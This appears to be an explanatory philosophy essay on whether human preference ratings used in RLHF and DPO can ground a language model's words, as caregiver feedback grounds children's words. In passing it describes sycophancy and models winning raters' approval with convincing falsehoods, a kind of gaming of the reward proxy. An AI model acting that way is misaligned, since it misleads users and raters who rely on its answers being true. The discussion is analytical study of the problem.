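# Caregiver feedback and human preference ratings: how they differ, and whether the differences matter for grounding words in the world

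## Two kinds of feedback and the argument about them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, a stage called pre-training. Developers then adjust the model, partly by asking people which of its answers they prefer. Young children also learn to talk among people who respond to what they say, and philosophers use this comparison when they argue about whether a model's words can be about the world.

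In an ordinary case of caregiver feedback, a girl of about eighteen months points over a fence at a cow and says "horse". Her father looks where she is pointing and says, "That's a cow. Big cow!" Within a few seconds, she has looked at the animal again, then at him, and tried the new word.

Elsewhere, a woman who rates chatbot answers for a living is comparing two answers to the question of why the English won the Battle of Crécy. Both give the longbow as the reason, but one dates the battle to 1346 and the other to 1356. She may know the date, look it up, or go by which answer reads better. She marks one as slightly better than the other and moves on to the next task.

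The father's remark is caregiver feedback, which is any response by a parent or other carer that depends on what a child has just said or done. The woman's mark is a preference rating, which is a person's judgment that one model output is better than another, collected to train the model. The father and the woman are both evaluators, meaning people who give feedback.

### Grounding

When the girl says "cow", her word is about cows, and would be even if nobody were there to interpret it. Grounding is whatever makes a word, or a state in a mind or machine, be about something in the world, however others interpret it.

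The standard illustration comes from Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar symbols with other unfamiliar symbols, so the learner goes from one to the next on what Harnad called a merry-go-round. A Chinese speaker could find meaning in whatever the learner copied out, but that meaning would be "parasitic" on the speaker's mind. A footnote adds that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary does. This is close to the worry about language models, which are pre-trained on enormous amounts of text.

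Harnad proposed grounding the first words in the senses. A person who can tell horses from mules and donkeys by sight has learned to pick out the features that separate them, and the word "horse" attaches to that ability. Someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" this way can then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes" alone. Feedback was already part of this proposal, since the learner sees examples, gets feedback on what they are called, and adjusts.

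People also use "grounding" for other things, such as the common ground between two speakers or the link between a word and a sensory memory. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five senses and argue that only referential grounding, the sense defined above, bears on Harnad's puzzle. The "vector" in their title refers to the long lists of numbers with which language models compute, and they grant that replacing symbols with numbers does not by itself solve the puzzle. They think that adding images or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They also distinguish grounding from understanding, because they think a system could have internal states that are about cows without knowing anything or having a mind at all.

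### How preference training works

Preference training means training a model on preference ratings. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually start with a pre-trained model that has also had some training on examples of requests and good responses. They collect prompts, the model writes two or more answers to each, and a rater says which answer is better, often on a graded scale. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Much of that detail never reaches the model, because developers commonly record only which answer the rater preferred before training. If several raters judge the same answers, someone must also combine their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*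 (Coyne, 2026) includes this step in the basic recipe.

Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a rater would score any output, including outputs no rater has seen. A standard formula turns the either-or choices into scores. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also keep the language model reasonably close to its earlier behaviour during this training. Raters never read most of the answers rewarded at this stage.

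Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), DPO is simpler but somewhat less robust, since noisy or flipped ratings can distort the result.

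With either method the rating is relative. Lambert points out that the winning answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, and sometimes all the answers are wrong. If both answers about Crécy had given the wrong year, the woman's choice between them would still have been usable data.

Human raters are no longer the only source of this kind of feedback. Collecting their judgments can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so many teams new to the method have a language model compare or score the answers instead. Some of these AI graders work from a written list of criteria. In *CoCA* (2026), for example, a large open-weight model judges a smaller model's answers to medical and scientific questions. Shi et al. (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave AI judges good reference answers to compare against, and models trained with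 these judges did about as well as models trained with a fine-tuned reward model.

Where a machine can check the answer, developers can use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic test such as running a piece of code or comparing a sum with its known solution. Automatic tests can also check whether a response follows certain instructions, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence begins with the letter g. Current post-training (everything that happens after pre-training) mixes all of these kinds of feedback, though Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown. The argument about approval applies mainly to the human preference data and does not automatically extend to a reward that depends on whether a program runs.

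### What caregivers do

The exchange at the fence fits a description that the psychologist Roger Brown gave in 1958 and that Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2021), in *Modeling the Interaction Between Perception-Based and Production-Based Learning*, quote at length. Brown called it the "original word game". An adult names things, the child guesses what sort of thing each name covers and tries the guess out on something new, and the adult corrects the misses. A good deal of caregiver feedback looks nothing like this, however. The main kinds are:

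- praise, such as "That's amazing!"
- correction, such as "No, that's a cow"
- a recast, in which the adult repeats what the child said with the error put right (the child says "he goed", the mother says "yes, he went")
- a clarification request, such as "Huh?" or "What?"
- acknowledgement, such as "Okay" or "Yeah"
- compliance with a request, as when a child says "uh" for "up" and the caregiver picks her up
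- an emotional response, such as a smile, or a puzzled or still face

Compliance is the easiest of these to overlook because the adult may not say anything. *Child-directed Listening* (2021), the source of the "uh" example, suggests that successful communication may itself be rewarding, in which case an adult gives feedback just by interpreting a child well. Nikolaus and Fourtassi observe that a child who asks for one thing and gets another also learns that something went wrong, although nobody has told her the right word.

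The boundaries between the kinds of feedback are loose. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) count "that's amazing!" as emotional feedback. They also add two subtler cues to the usual ones: whether the adult stays on the child's topic, and whether the adult reuses the child's sentence pattern, for example by answering "I eat" with "Mommy eats too". Explicit correction of grammar is rare. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that researchers disagree about how much correction is available to children learning a first language and how well it works.

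Caregiver feedback is similar enough in form to preference ratings that researchers can train language models on it using much the same method. Liu and colleagues pre-trained small language models on speech addressed to children, taken from CHILDES, a collection of recorded conversations between children and their carers. They then built a reward model for each type of caregiver feedback, which predicted how caregivers would respond to a given utterance, and used these to train the language models much as in RLHF. Rewarding utterances whose pattern a caregiver would be likely to reuse raised the estimated chance that a generated sentence was grammatical by about six to eight percentage points, while rewarding those likely to draw a warm reaction lowered it by three or four. The study measured grammar and has no bearing on whether the models' words were about anything, but because the two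 types of feedback had opposite effects, "approval" is too coarse a term for what children get.

### The dispute in three moves

The argument begins with Coelho Mollo and Millière, who hold that preference training can ground a model's internal states. If raters prefer the more accurate of two answers, training will tend to keep the states that help the model get facts right. Those states gain a function, and whether they succeed at it depends on how the world is. According to teleosemantics, the theory they favour, a state with such a function and the right causal links to the world is about the thing it tracks. After their paper was published in a journal in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière repeated the case in a blog post and still called the appeal to fine-tuning their most straightforward argument. The next three moves in the debate are about whether raters' approval can ground a model's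 states in this way.

1. The approval-versus-truth objection. Preference training rewards what people approve of, so it can tie words only to approval and not to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, allows that raters apply standards such as factual accuracy. What enters the model, though, is a score for a piece of text, and the connection to the world stays behind with the rater. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes a similar line: models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply the training data and the ratings, and those people can easily distort them.

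2. The tu quoque reply (Latin for "you too"). Children also learn from people who approve and correct. If learning from approval cut a learner's words off from the world, it would do so for the girl at the fence, and hardly anyone thinks that her word "cow" is about her father's approval. The objection must therefore have gone wrong somewhere. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a neighbouring point about hearsay. Most people have never been anywhere near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, yet when they talk about it, enriched uranium is what they are talking about.

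3. The rejoinder that the cases differ. A child gets approval while living among the things she talks about, and a model does not. Cojocariu's example is the word "hot", where the pressure on the child comes from the burn and not from anyone's opinion of her English. In a discussion of how children learn grammar, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes human learning as "much more interactive, iterative, grounded, and embodied" than a model's, and the rejoinder needs something of that sort to be true of words and their objects as well.

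If the reply succeeds, it defeats only one argument that a model's words lack grounding, and they may still lack it for some other reason. For the rejoinder to succeed, its proponents must identify a difference between the two kinds of feedback that explains why a child's words are grounded and a model's are not. Any two situations differ in countless ways (here, the father speaks and the rater clicks a button), and most of those differences are irrelevant to grounding.

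Five main differences between the two kinds of feedback might matter. The first is amount, meaning how many responses a child receives over the years in which she learns to talk, and how many ratings go into a model. The second is timing. The father answers within a second or two, whereas the companies that sell ratings deliver them in weekly batches, by Lambert's account. The third is richness, or how much a single response conveys. The father supplied the right word, while the rater may only choose between two answers. The fourth is a shared setting. Father and daughter are looking at the same cow and each knows the other is looking, which psychologists call joint attention. The rater and the model share only a text. The fifth is evaluator access, meaning how well the person giving the feedback can tell whether the thing said is true. The father can see the cow, but the rater has to know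 the year of Crécy already or look it up in another text.

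## The objection that preference training rewards approval and not truth

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for grounding. An internal state must carry information about some part of the world, and evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carries that information.

Information in this sense is common, because every effect carries information about its causes, as smoke does about fire. But a state that is about something must be able to misrepresent it, and carrying information leaves no room for error. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and also to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn. Whether the response to the triangle counts as an error depends on what the cells are for.

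This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of selection. On the leading account of biological function, a trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait still exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping kept their owners alive, so pumping is their function. Edge cells have the function of detecting edges because evolution preserved them for that effect, and they fail at it when they respond to the illusory edges of the Kanizsa triangle. Learning can also give states functions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers have not agreed on how to extend the account beyond natural selection.

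A language model meets the information condition fairly easily, since people who live in the world wrote the text it learned from. The selection condition is harder because success at the immediate task of pre-training depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a world-involving function, meaning a job that a state acquired through selection or learning and whose success depends on how the world is. Their main argument is about preference training, though they also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes supply such a function.

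Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with a simplified case. Developers collect pairs of answers from a model that already follows instructions. Human judges rank each pair only by which answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods, and the developers apply DPO to these rankings. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model produce accurate answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the world, so both conditions are met. Real raters also look for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think these standards involve the world as well, since whether advice helps somebody depends on more than its wording.

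On this theory, whether a state is grounded depends on why training kept it. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with exactly the same parameters, the numbers that fix how a model behaves. One has been through preference training, while the other had only pre-training and arrived at the same numbers by a fluke. The two would respond identically to any question, yet the second lacks whatever grounding the first owes to preference training. Because a model's present behaviour can't make up for the wrong training history, it matters whether preference training selects for truth at all.

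### What a vote rewards

For a single pair of answers to a prompt, DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

−log σ( β × [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the answer the rater preferred and l is the one she rejected. π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this training. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as w becomes more probable relative to l.

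The date of the Battle of Crécy does not appear in this formula. It can affect training only by affecting which answer the rater labels w. If she marks the answer with the wrong date as better, the model learns from her label in the same way. An answer's success therefore depends on whether it looks true to her, not on whether it is true. The objector concludes that the model's states acquire the function of seeming true to raters.

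An argument in Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) can be used to support this conclusion, although he rejects it. He argues that pre-training does not penalize a falsehood if it is the most likely continuation of a text, so the task of a model with pre-training alone is to produce probable text. He thinks RLHF is different, because raters mark answers down for being false or incoherent. In his own example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A pre-trained model that keeps answering "Warsaw" still succeeds at its task, because people still write "Warsaw". But if the raters missed the news too, they will prefer "Warsaw", and preference training will not penalize the falsehood either.

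Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same objection in August 2024, when he called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He complained that it gives high scores to the kind of answers raters tend to like, which is a stand-in for solving the problem correctly.

Someone who raises this objection can accept that preference training leaves a model some connection to the world, since raters are part of the world and what they approve of is a fact about them. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes the failure as "target mismatch", in which a model may track its raters' approval very accurately while everyone else assesses its statements against the facts. His clearest case is sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Reynolds does not dispute that models' states can be grounded, but his point makes a more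 exact objection possible. When a model gives 1346 as the date of Crécy, the state behind the answer may be about what raters will accept as the date, and not about when the battle took place.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem in frogs for decades. As Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes it, a leopard frog sees too poorly to tell a fly from a bee or a pellet. It shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves past at the right distance and speed. Where frogs evolved, enough of those things were flies to keep the frogs fed. (Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually ignore this to keep the example simple.)

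Evolution could have selected the frog's detector for flies, food, or small dark moving things, since all three were present whenever an ancestral frog got a meal. Which one it was determines what counts as an error. A frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake if its inner state means "fly", but not if the state means "small dark moving thing". Jerry Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, traced the problem to the phrase "selected for". Selection for catching flies is not the same as selection for catching dark specks, even if every fly in the area is a dark speck and every dark speck is a fly.

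In preference training, a convincing falsehood can win a rater's approval. But accurate answers usually also seem accurate to a competent rater, so an internal state that helped a model produce them served both truth and approval at once.

Many philosophers try to settle what the frog's detector is for by asking what would have evolved if flies, food and dark specks had not occurred together. If flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles, and if the dark specks had all been pellets, the detector would never have evolved. They conclude that the detector is for flies, or for food, and that the dark speck is only the sign the frog uses to find them.

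The same reasoning seems to count against Coelho Mollo and Millière. A frog gets no food from a pellet, but a model still gets a rater's vote for a convincing falsehood. If raters had preferred well-written errors to badly written truths, training would have strengthened whatever produced those errors. Approval seems to play the role that food plays for the frog, with truth as one of the things that usually earn approval.

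Taken this far, however, the reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion, as a parody by Goode and Griffiths, reported by Artiga, shows. If flies had not improved frogs' chances of surviving and breeding, evolution would have favoured catching something else that did. By that logic, the frog's state means "fitness-enhancing thing", and so does every other state that natural selection has produced in any animal. Approval has much the same role in preference training as fitness has in evolution. Training selects for winning raters' votes, so the fact that everything it strengthened helped to win votes is not enough to establish the objection.

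Artiga thinks that both the original reasoning and the parody misuse the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for*. Sober illustrates it with a child's toy that has three levels separated by layers with holes in them, with smaller holes in the lower layer. The small balls in the toy are all red. After a good shake the red balls are at the bottom, so there has been selection *of* red balls. But there was selection *for* smallness, because the holes let balls through according to their size, regardless of colour.

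Whether a rater's vote rewards truth depends on which property of the answer decided it. The main alternative to truth is whatever makes an answer look right, such as a confident tone, precise-looking numbers, or agreement with what the rater already believes. If the woman comparing the two answers about Crécy looks up the year, the real date influences her vote through chronicles and reference books. Had the English won the battle in 1356, the books would give 1356 and she would have chosen the other answer. If she goes by which answer reads better, the date has no influence. She may still choose the accurate answer, but her vote rewards its prose. Reynolds sets much the same condition, arguing that rater feedback corrects a model towards the truth only if the rater's judgment draws on some route to the facts, such as checking a record.

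Even a careful rater's vote connects the model to the facts only indirectly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Certain ocean bacteria cannot live with much oxygen. They carry tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. Fred Dretske, who made the case famous, saw that this could be described as a mistake about where the mud was or as a correct response to the local magnetic field. Evolution selected for both finding the mud and following the field, since the bacteria find the mud by following the field.

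Dretske suggested that a creature represents a distant thing, and not just nearby signs of it, if the creature can keep learning new signs, because then no fixed list of signs covers everything it responds to. Similarly, a model might do better with many raters who know different things and check answers in different ways. An answer that pleases one rater will often not please another, and the truth may be the only thing that pleases them all. Barry Loewer objected that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of signs is finite after all, and the same objection applies to models because training runs also end.

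### Telling truth and approval apart

Fodor agreed that experiments can separate properties that normally go together. In a published reply to critics, which Steven Poole quotes, he used the example of white bears, which selection may have favoured either for being white or for matching their surroundings. The two hypotheses make different predictions about what would have happened in an orange environment. He complained that the theory of natural selection does not determine which is correct.

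Developers can keep every pair of answers and every vote, so in principle someone could check the answers against the facts and sort the pairs. There is no comparable record of what ancestral frogs swallowed.

| Pair of answers | Rater's choice | What the vote favours |
|---|---|---|
| The more accurate answer also looks better | The accurate answer | Truth and appearance alike |
| The less accurate answer looks better | The accurate answer | Truth |
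| The less accurate answer looks better | The inaccurate answer | Appearance |
| Both answers are equally accurate | Either | Something other than accuracy |

Only pairs in which the less accurate answer looks better can separate the two hypotheses. If raters usually preferred the more accurate answer in such pairs, a state that tracked the facts would have earned the model more votes than one that merely helped it sound right, which would be good evidence for Coelho Mollo and Millière. If raters usually preferred the less accurate answer, the evidence would favour the objector. Experimenters have studied cases in which approval and correctness diverge, and the result probably depends on the subject, since a rater can check a well-known date more easily than a claim about a rare disease. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for this in a footnote that limits their claim to domains in which preference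 training emphasised factual accuracy.

Their simplified case avoids the problem because its judges rank answers only by truthfulness. If this means that the judges *try* to rank by truthfulness, they can still be fooled, and the objection stands. If it means that they always succeed, approval always matches truth, and the voting record cannot be used to distinguish the two. It then matters why the judges succeed. If they succeed by checking the answers against the facts, the facts explain their votes, and the argument works. But judges who can check every answer have excellent access to the facts, which real raters may not have.

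Sorting the votes would show what training rewarded. To find out what the model came to rely on, Williams proposes intervening on the model directly. He is interested in internal layouts that mirror something outside the model, such as an arrangement of country and city names that matches each country to its capital. Such a layout might instead match each country to the city people mention most often with it. The two patterns usually agree, but he expects them to differ for Australia and Nigeria, because people write more about Sydney than Canberra and more about Lagos than Abuja. An experimenter could push the layout towards one pattern or the other and see which change improves the model's performance more.

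A test of the objection would compare the actual capitals with what raters believe the capitals to be. In the nearest experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the internal states of two models as they processed city names. Pushing the states away from a city's true location made the models much worse at naming its country, and pushing them towards it helped a little. Neither model had been through RLHF, and the experimenters did not try a rival pattern, such as raters' beliefs about where the cities are.

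Another difficulty with the proposed experiment is that it needs a measure of performance. For models with RLHF, Williams would measure how well their answers track the truth, because he has already concluded that this is their task. Someone who thinks their task is to win approval would count votes. The experiment could show which pattern helps more with true answers and which helps more with votes, but it could not show which of these is the models' task.

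### Whether frequent error matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière anticipate the complaint that language models often get things wrong. They reply that a model can hallucinate (state falsehoods fluently) and still have states that are about the world, provided that training selected those states for carrying information about it. An example from biology supports them. An animal may do well to treat every rustle in the grass as a predator, because missing a real one can be fatal and a false alarm does little harm. Its predator detector would be wrong most of the time but would still be about predators.

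This is a good answer to the argument that hallucinations show a lack of grounding, but it does little against the approval-versus-truth objection, because the objector denies the proviso. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that the Battle of Crécy took place in 1356, and she rewards the model for giving that date. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the model's internal state had the function of tracking the date, so it failed and was rewarded anyway. The objector thinks the state's function was to produce answers the rater would approve of, and that it did this perfectly. The two sides can agree on how often the model gives false dates and still disagree about whether those answers are failures.

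In another footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside worries about which content a state has, which they regard as metaphysical and less pressing once theories of content are treated as scientific explanations. Bergman (2024) also argues that such theories can accept some indeterminacy. That seems reasonable for the frog, since little depends on whether its state means "fly" or "food", and both are in its environment. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for the model, because its state could mean either the date of a battle or what people will accept as the date, and the two sides disagree about which it is.

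This is harder for Coelho Mollo and Millière because they suggest in their blog post that a model's states may have "alien" content, tracking features that matter for prediction, reward or control without matching human concepts. A state that tracked what raters will accept could have such content, and it would then be about something in the world without being about the Battle of Crécy.

Williams's discussion of pre-training suggests a better answer. Suppose a model has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then replace them with wrong ones. One part of the model would then have the task of representing the real capitals correctly, even though the task of the whole model would be to produce probable text.

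Preference training could work in the same way. A model that wins approval by telling people what they want to hear may still need an accurate record of the facts, if only to determine when to depart from it. That record would have the function of tracking the world even if training selected the model only for approval. Similarly, evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring, and the heart's function is still to pump blood. So rewarding approval does not necessarily tie a model's words only to approval. The objector must also show that no internal state helped to win approval by tracking the facts. That is plausible where raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, but much less so where they check the answers.

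This answer shows only that such states are possible. Williams has the same reservation about pre-training, where a model might get a probable answer directly from patterns among words, without any internal map of the world. A model might likewise learn which phrases please raters without keeping any record of the facts, perhaps on some subjects but not others.

### Grindrod's complaint

Grindrod (2024) raises a different objection in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. He finds it odd that fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. People began to ask whether language models mean anything because the models had become so impressive, which he credits to pre-training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could already act as a chatbot before any fine-tuning, and it improved on the best earlier results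 in a range of language tasks, including results from older models that had been fine-tuned. Developers had also been using fine-tuning for quite some time. Grindrod still thinks models' outputs are meaningful because they belong to an existing public language, which does not require the model to have grounded internal states of its own.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from being meaningful. Many simple organisms have internal states that are about things in their surroundings, and a complicated system could produce impressive results without any such states. A stage of training matters only if it introduces a standard of success that depends on the world, and a short stage can do this as well as a long one.

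This is correct but incomplete, and the premise that fine-tuning is marginal is also dated. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that fine-tuning has become steadily more central to what models can do. Reynolds adds that philosophers who disagree about its importance are often asking different questions. Grindrod asks whether a model's outputs are meaningful, while Ruyant asks what a model represents and holds that fine-tuning settles this by fixing which answers count as appropriate. Accepting either view leaves open whether raters' votes push a model towards the facts. A brief round of votes from raters who check dates could give one of the model's internal states the function of tracking dates, while a much longer round from raters who judge by style might never do so.

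## The reply that children also learn from approval

To get from how preference training works to what a model's words can be about, the approval-versus-truth objection needs a general assumption about what approval can teach. The tu quoque reply is an argument against that assumption:

1. The objection assumes that if other people's approval taught a learner to use a word, the word answers only to approval and not to the world.
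2. Other people's approval taught some children to use some of their words.
3. Those words are about the world.
4. The assumption is therefore false.

People can mean two things by this reply. The weaker claim is that the objection is too broad, because it would also count against children's words. The stronger claim is that models' words are grounded in the same way children's are.

The four steps support only the weak reading. The strong reading would require identifying what grounds a child's word "cow" and then finding the same thing in a model. Approval alone can't be what grounds the word, since an owner can use approval to train a parrot to squawk "cow", and hardly anyone thinks the parrot is talking about cattle. This example doesn't count against the weak reading, which requires only that approval doesn't rule grounding out.

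### One case is enough

The assumption in step 1 covers every learner and every word, so one exception refutes it, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd. Even if most children learned most of their words by listening, one word that one child learned from approval would refute the assumption, provided nobody disputed that the word was about something.

Defenders of the reply may do better to cite deliberate teaching than ordinary toddlers, because psychologists disagree about how much toddlers learn from feedback. Sundberg, in *Verbal Behavior*, presents language programmes for children with autism and other developmental disabilities. The programmes build on the psychologist B. F. Skinner's analysis of speech as behaviour that other people reward. A teacher might hold up a ball, wait for the word and praise the child for saying it. If the child later asks for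 the ball, or fetches it from another room when someone mentions it, it would be unreasonable to insist that her word is about praise.

An objector could narrow the assumption to learners who have only approval to learn from. The child in the lesson can also see the ball, so perhaps seeing it connects the word to the ball, and the praise only tells her which sound to make. The narrower assumption is consistent with the child's case, but it doesn't apply to models, which don't learn from approval alone either. They go through pre-training before preference training, and the objector would have to show separately that pre-training gives them nothing comparable to what the child gets from looking. That may be true, but it is a new argument that doesn't depend on any flaw in approval.

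The reply has an unfortunate name, because "tu quoque" is also the name of a fallacy. When a doctor who smokes tells a patient to stop, and the patient answers that the doctor smokes too, the patient is treating a fact about the critic as a reason to reject the criticism. Smoking is still bad for the patient's lungs. The reply about children applies the critic's assumption to a second case and gets a false result. This is an ordinary way to refute a general claim, and it doesn't depend on anything the critic does. The critic can still accept the result and deny that children's words are about the world, but the charge against models would then lose most of its interest, because models would lack only something that children lack too.

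### Speech as rewarded behaviour

Step 2 has a long history. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) defined verbal behaviour as "behavior reinforced through the mediation of other persons". Reinforcing behaviour means following it with something that makes it more likely to happen again. A thirsty man can walk to a drinking fountain by himself, but asking for a glass of water works only if somebody brings him one.

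In this theory, approval such as a nod, a smile or "Right!" works as a reward whether the child is hungry, thirsty or neither, because it usually comes from people who also supply many other good things. Skinner thought this was how words came to depend on things. Suppose adults give a child sweets whenever she says "candy". She will say it most when she wants sweets, so her listeners will learn mainly what she wants. If the adults instead give her only approval, and only when the word fits what is in front of her, then what is in front of her determines which word she says, whatever she wants. Skinner called a word under this sort of control a "tact", a term he coined to suggest contact with the world. In his standard case, a red object is in view, an adult asks what colour it is, the child says "red", and the adult, who can also see the object, says "Right!"

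Skinner thought that approval could put the world in control of a learner's words, whereas the objector thinks that approval comes between the two. Approval can do this only if it depends on the facts. Skinner thought it often does, because people have to act on the reports they hear and so reward accurate ones. For example, when one person answers the telephone and calls out "Telephone for you", the other thanks her and takes the call, but won't stay grateful if the call turns out to be for somebody else.

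Skinner also described a troubadour who begins by recounting real heroic exploits. His listeners applaud most at the parts that interest or flatter them, so he repeats and expands those parts in later tellings, until he is describing scenes he never saw. This can continue because the audience doesn't have to act on the story. Skinner also reports an experiment by Greenspoon in which the experimenter gave a slight sign of approval, such as a smile or a nod, whenever the subject said a plural noun. Subjects said plural nouns more often, though the approval didn't connect the words to anything in particular.

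Skinner's account therefore supports the weak reading, but not the claim that approval grounds words automatically. A model whose raters check dates is somewhat like the child who wins approval for calling a red object "red". If its raters go by how well an answer reads, it is closer to the troubadour, whose stories are shaped by what pleases his audience.

Defenders of the reply who borrow from Skinner need his account of how children learn words without his view of what words are. He refused to say that a tact "refers to" or "describes" anything. He held that the only useful relation was that the presence of the thing makes the word more likely. Anyone who accepted this view would have to give up step 3 or turn it into a claim about probabilities. Skinner also offered little evidence for his account of learning. He called the book an "exercise in interpretation" and relied on what he took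 to be well-known facts.

The philosopher W. V. Quine relied on a similar picture in *Word and Object* (1960), which begins by calling language "a social art" that people can learn only from cues that others can also observe. The girl at the fence can learn what "cow" means only from what people say and do, and the circumstances in which they do it. If depending on other people in this way cut a learner's words off from the world, nobody's words would be about anything. This may be the best version of the tu quoque, because it doesn't require showing that children need praise.

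*Two hot takes about Quine* (2023), a forum post, describes Quine's picture as supervised learning, in which parents reward a baby for sounds close to "mama". It criticizes him for neglecting the learning that has to happen without such guidance. This criticism doesn't weaken the comparison with models, because pre-training also happens without anyone responding to the model's output.

Quine's *The Roots of Reference* (1973) is less helpful to the strong reading. Quine finds little mystery in how people learn observation sentences, such as "It's raining", which anyone present can accept or reject by looking. Learning to speak of objects takes longer, because a child must first master words such as "same", "another", "that" and "it", along with the plural "-s". By this standard, a toddler who says "cow" at the right moments may not yet be speaking of cows as things she could count or meet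 again. A defender of the weak reading who wants an uncontested case would do better to use an older child who can say that this is the same cow as yesterday.

A model trained only on text has roughly the opposite abilities. After pre-training it is fluent with "same" and "another", but it has never accepted or rejected "It's raining" by looking. If children need to learn observation sentences first, they and the model learn to talk about objects in very different ways, and anyone defending the strong reading would have to explain why the difference doesn't matter.

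Step 2 also has opponents. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky objected that Skinner had neglected the child's own contribution and so left a vast, unanalysed part of language learning to "generalization". If learning depends mostly on what the child brings to it, similar feedback is a poor reason to expect similar results in a model, which weakens the case for the strong reading. The objection doesn't refute the weak reading, because a child may need a rich innate endowment to learn the word "ball" and still have learned it through praise.

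### Preference training as interaction

Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025) say that linguists influenced by Chomsky came to treat feedback as unimportant. In *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, they use language models to argue that it matters. They treat a pre-trained model as an idealized version of a learner who only absorbs patterns in what others say, and RLHF as "idealized language feedback" that brings the learner closer to what a community of speakers expects.

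Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues draw their evidence from two old models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, one with RLHF and one without. Both models had to continue sentences such as "The dog with the cats..." with either "is" or "are". People tend to make mistakes here because the plural "cats" is next to the verb, even though the subject is "dog". The researchers compared the models' scores on nine types of sentence with people's scores from an earlier experiment. The correlation with people's scores was 0.86 for the model with RLHF and −0.04, or almost none, for the model without it.

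RLHF made the model resemble people more closely, but it did not improve the model's grammar. On sentences like the one about the dog and the cats, the model chose the correct verb 97 percent of the time without RLHF and only 28 percent with it. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues suggest that raters may have unknowingly preferred some answers with agreement errors, so that training brought out a tendency the model already had.

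Since OpenAI had also trained the later model to follow instructions, comparing two models can't show which step made the difference. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) avoided this problem by testing three versions of GPT-3: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained with RLHF. The tasks covered verb agreement, judging whether sentences were acceptable, and knowledge of events. The RLHF version gave the most human-like answers, including human-like errors. It also tended to be uncertain where people disagreed.

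These results support the idea that both kinds of feedback pull a speaker towards a community. They give little support to the claim that the feedback grounds anything, and an objector could fairly cite them against it. On the sentence about the dog and the cats, the model with RLHF followed people's habits where they differed from the rules of English. One would expect this if preference training tied models to people and not to correctness, although verb agreement is a matter of grammar and the result may not carry over to facts.

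People and language models may also make similar errors for different reasons. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues think it unlikely that people make agreement errors because of feedback, and they deny that RLHF is fully comparable with the feedback people get. Similar errors are therefore weak evidence that people and models learn in similar ways, which the strong reading requires.

### A simulated parent and child

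Putting a model in the child's place tests the comparison more directly. Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, built a very small language model, with about 2.9 million parameters, and pre-trained it on roughly 725,000 words that American parents had said to infants up to a year old. They then had it talk to Google's Gemini, a much larger model, which played the parent.

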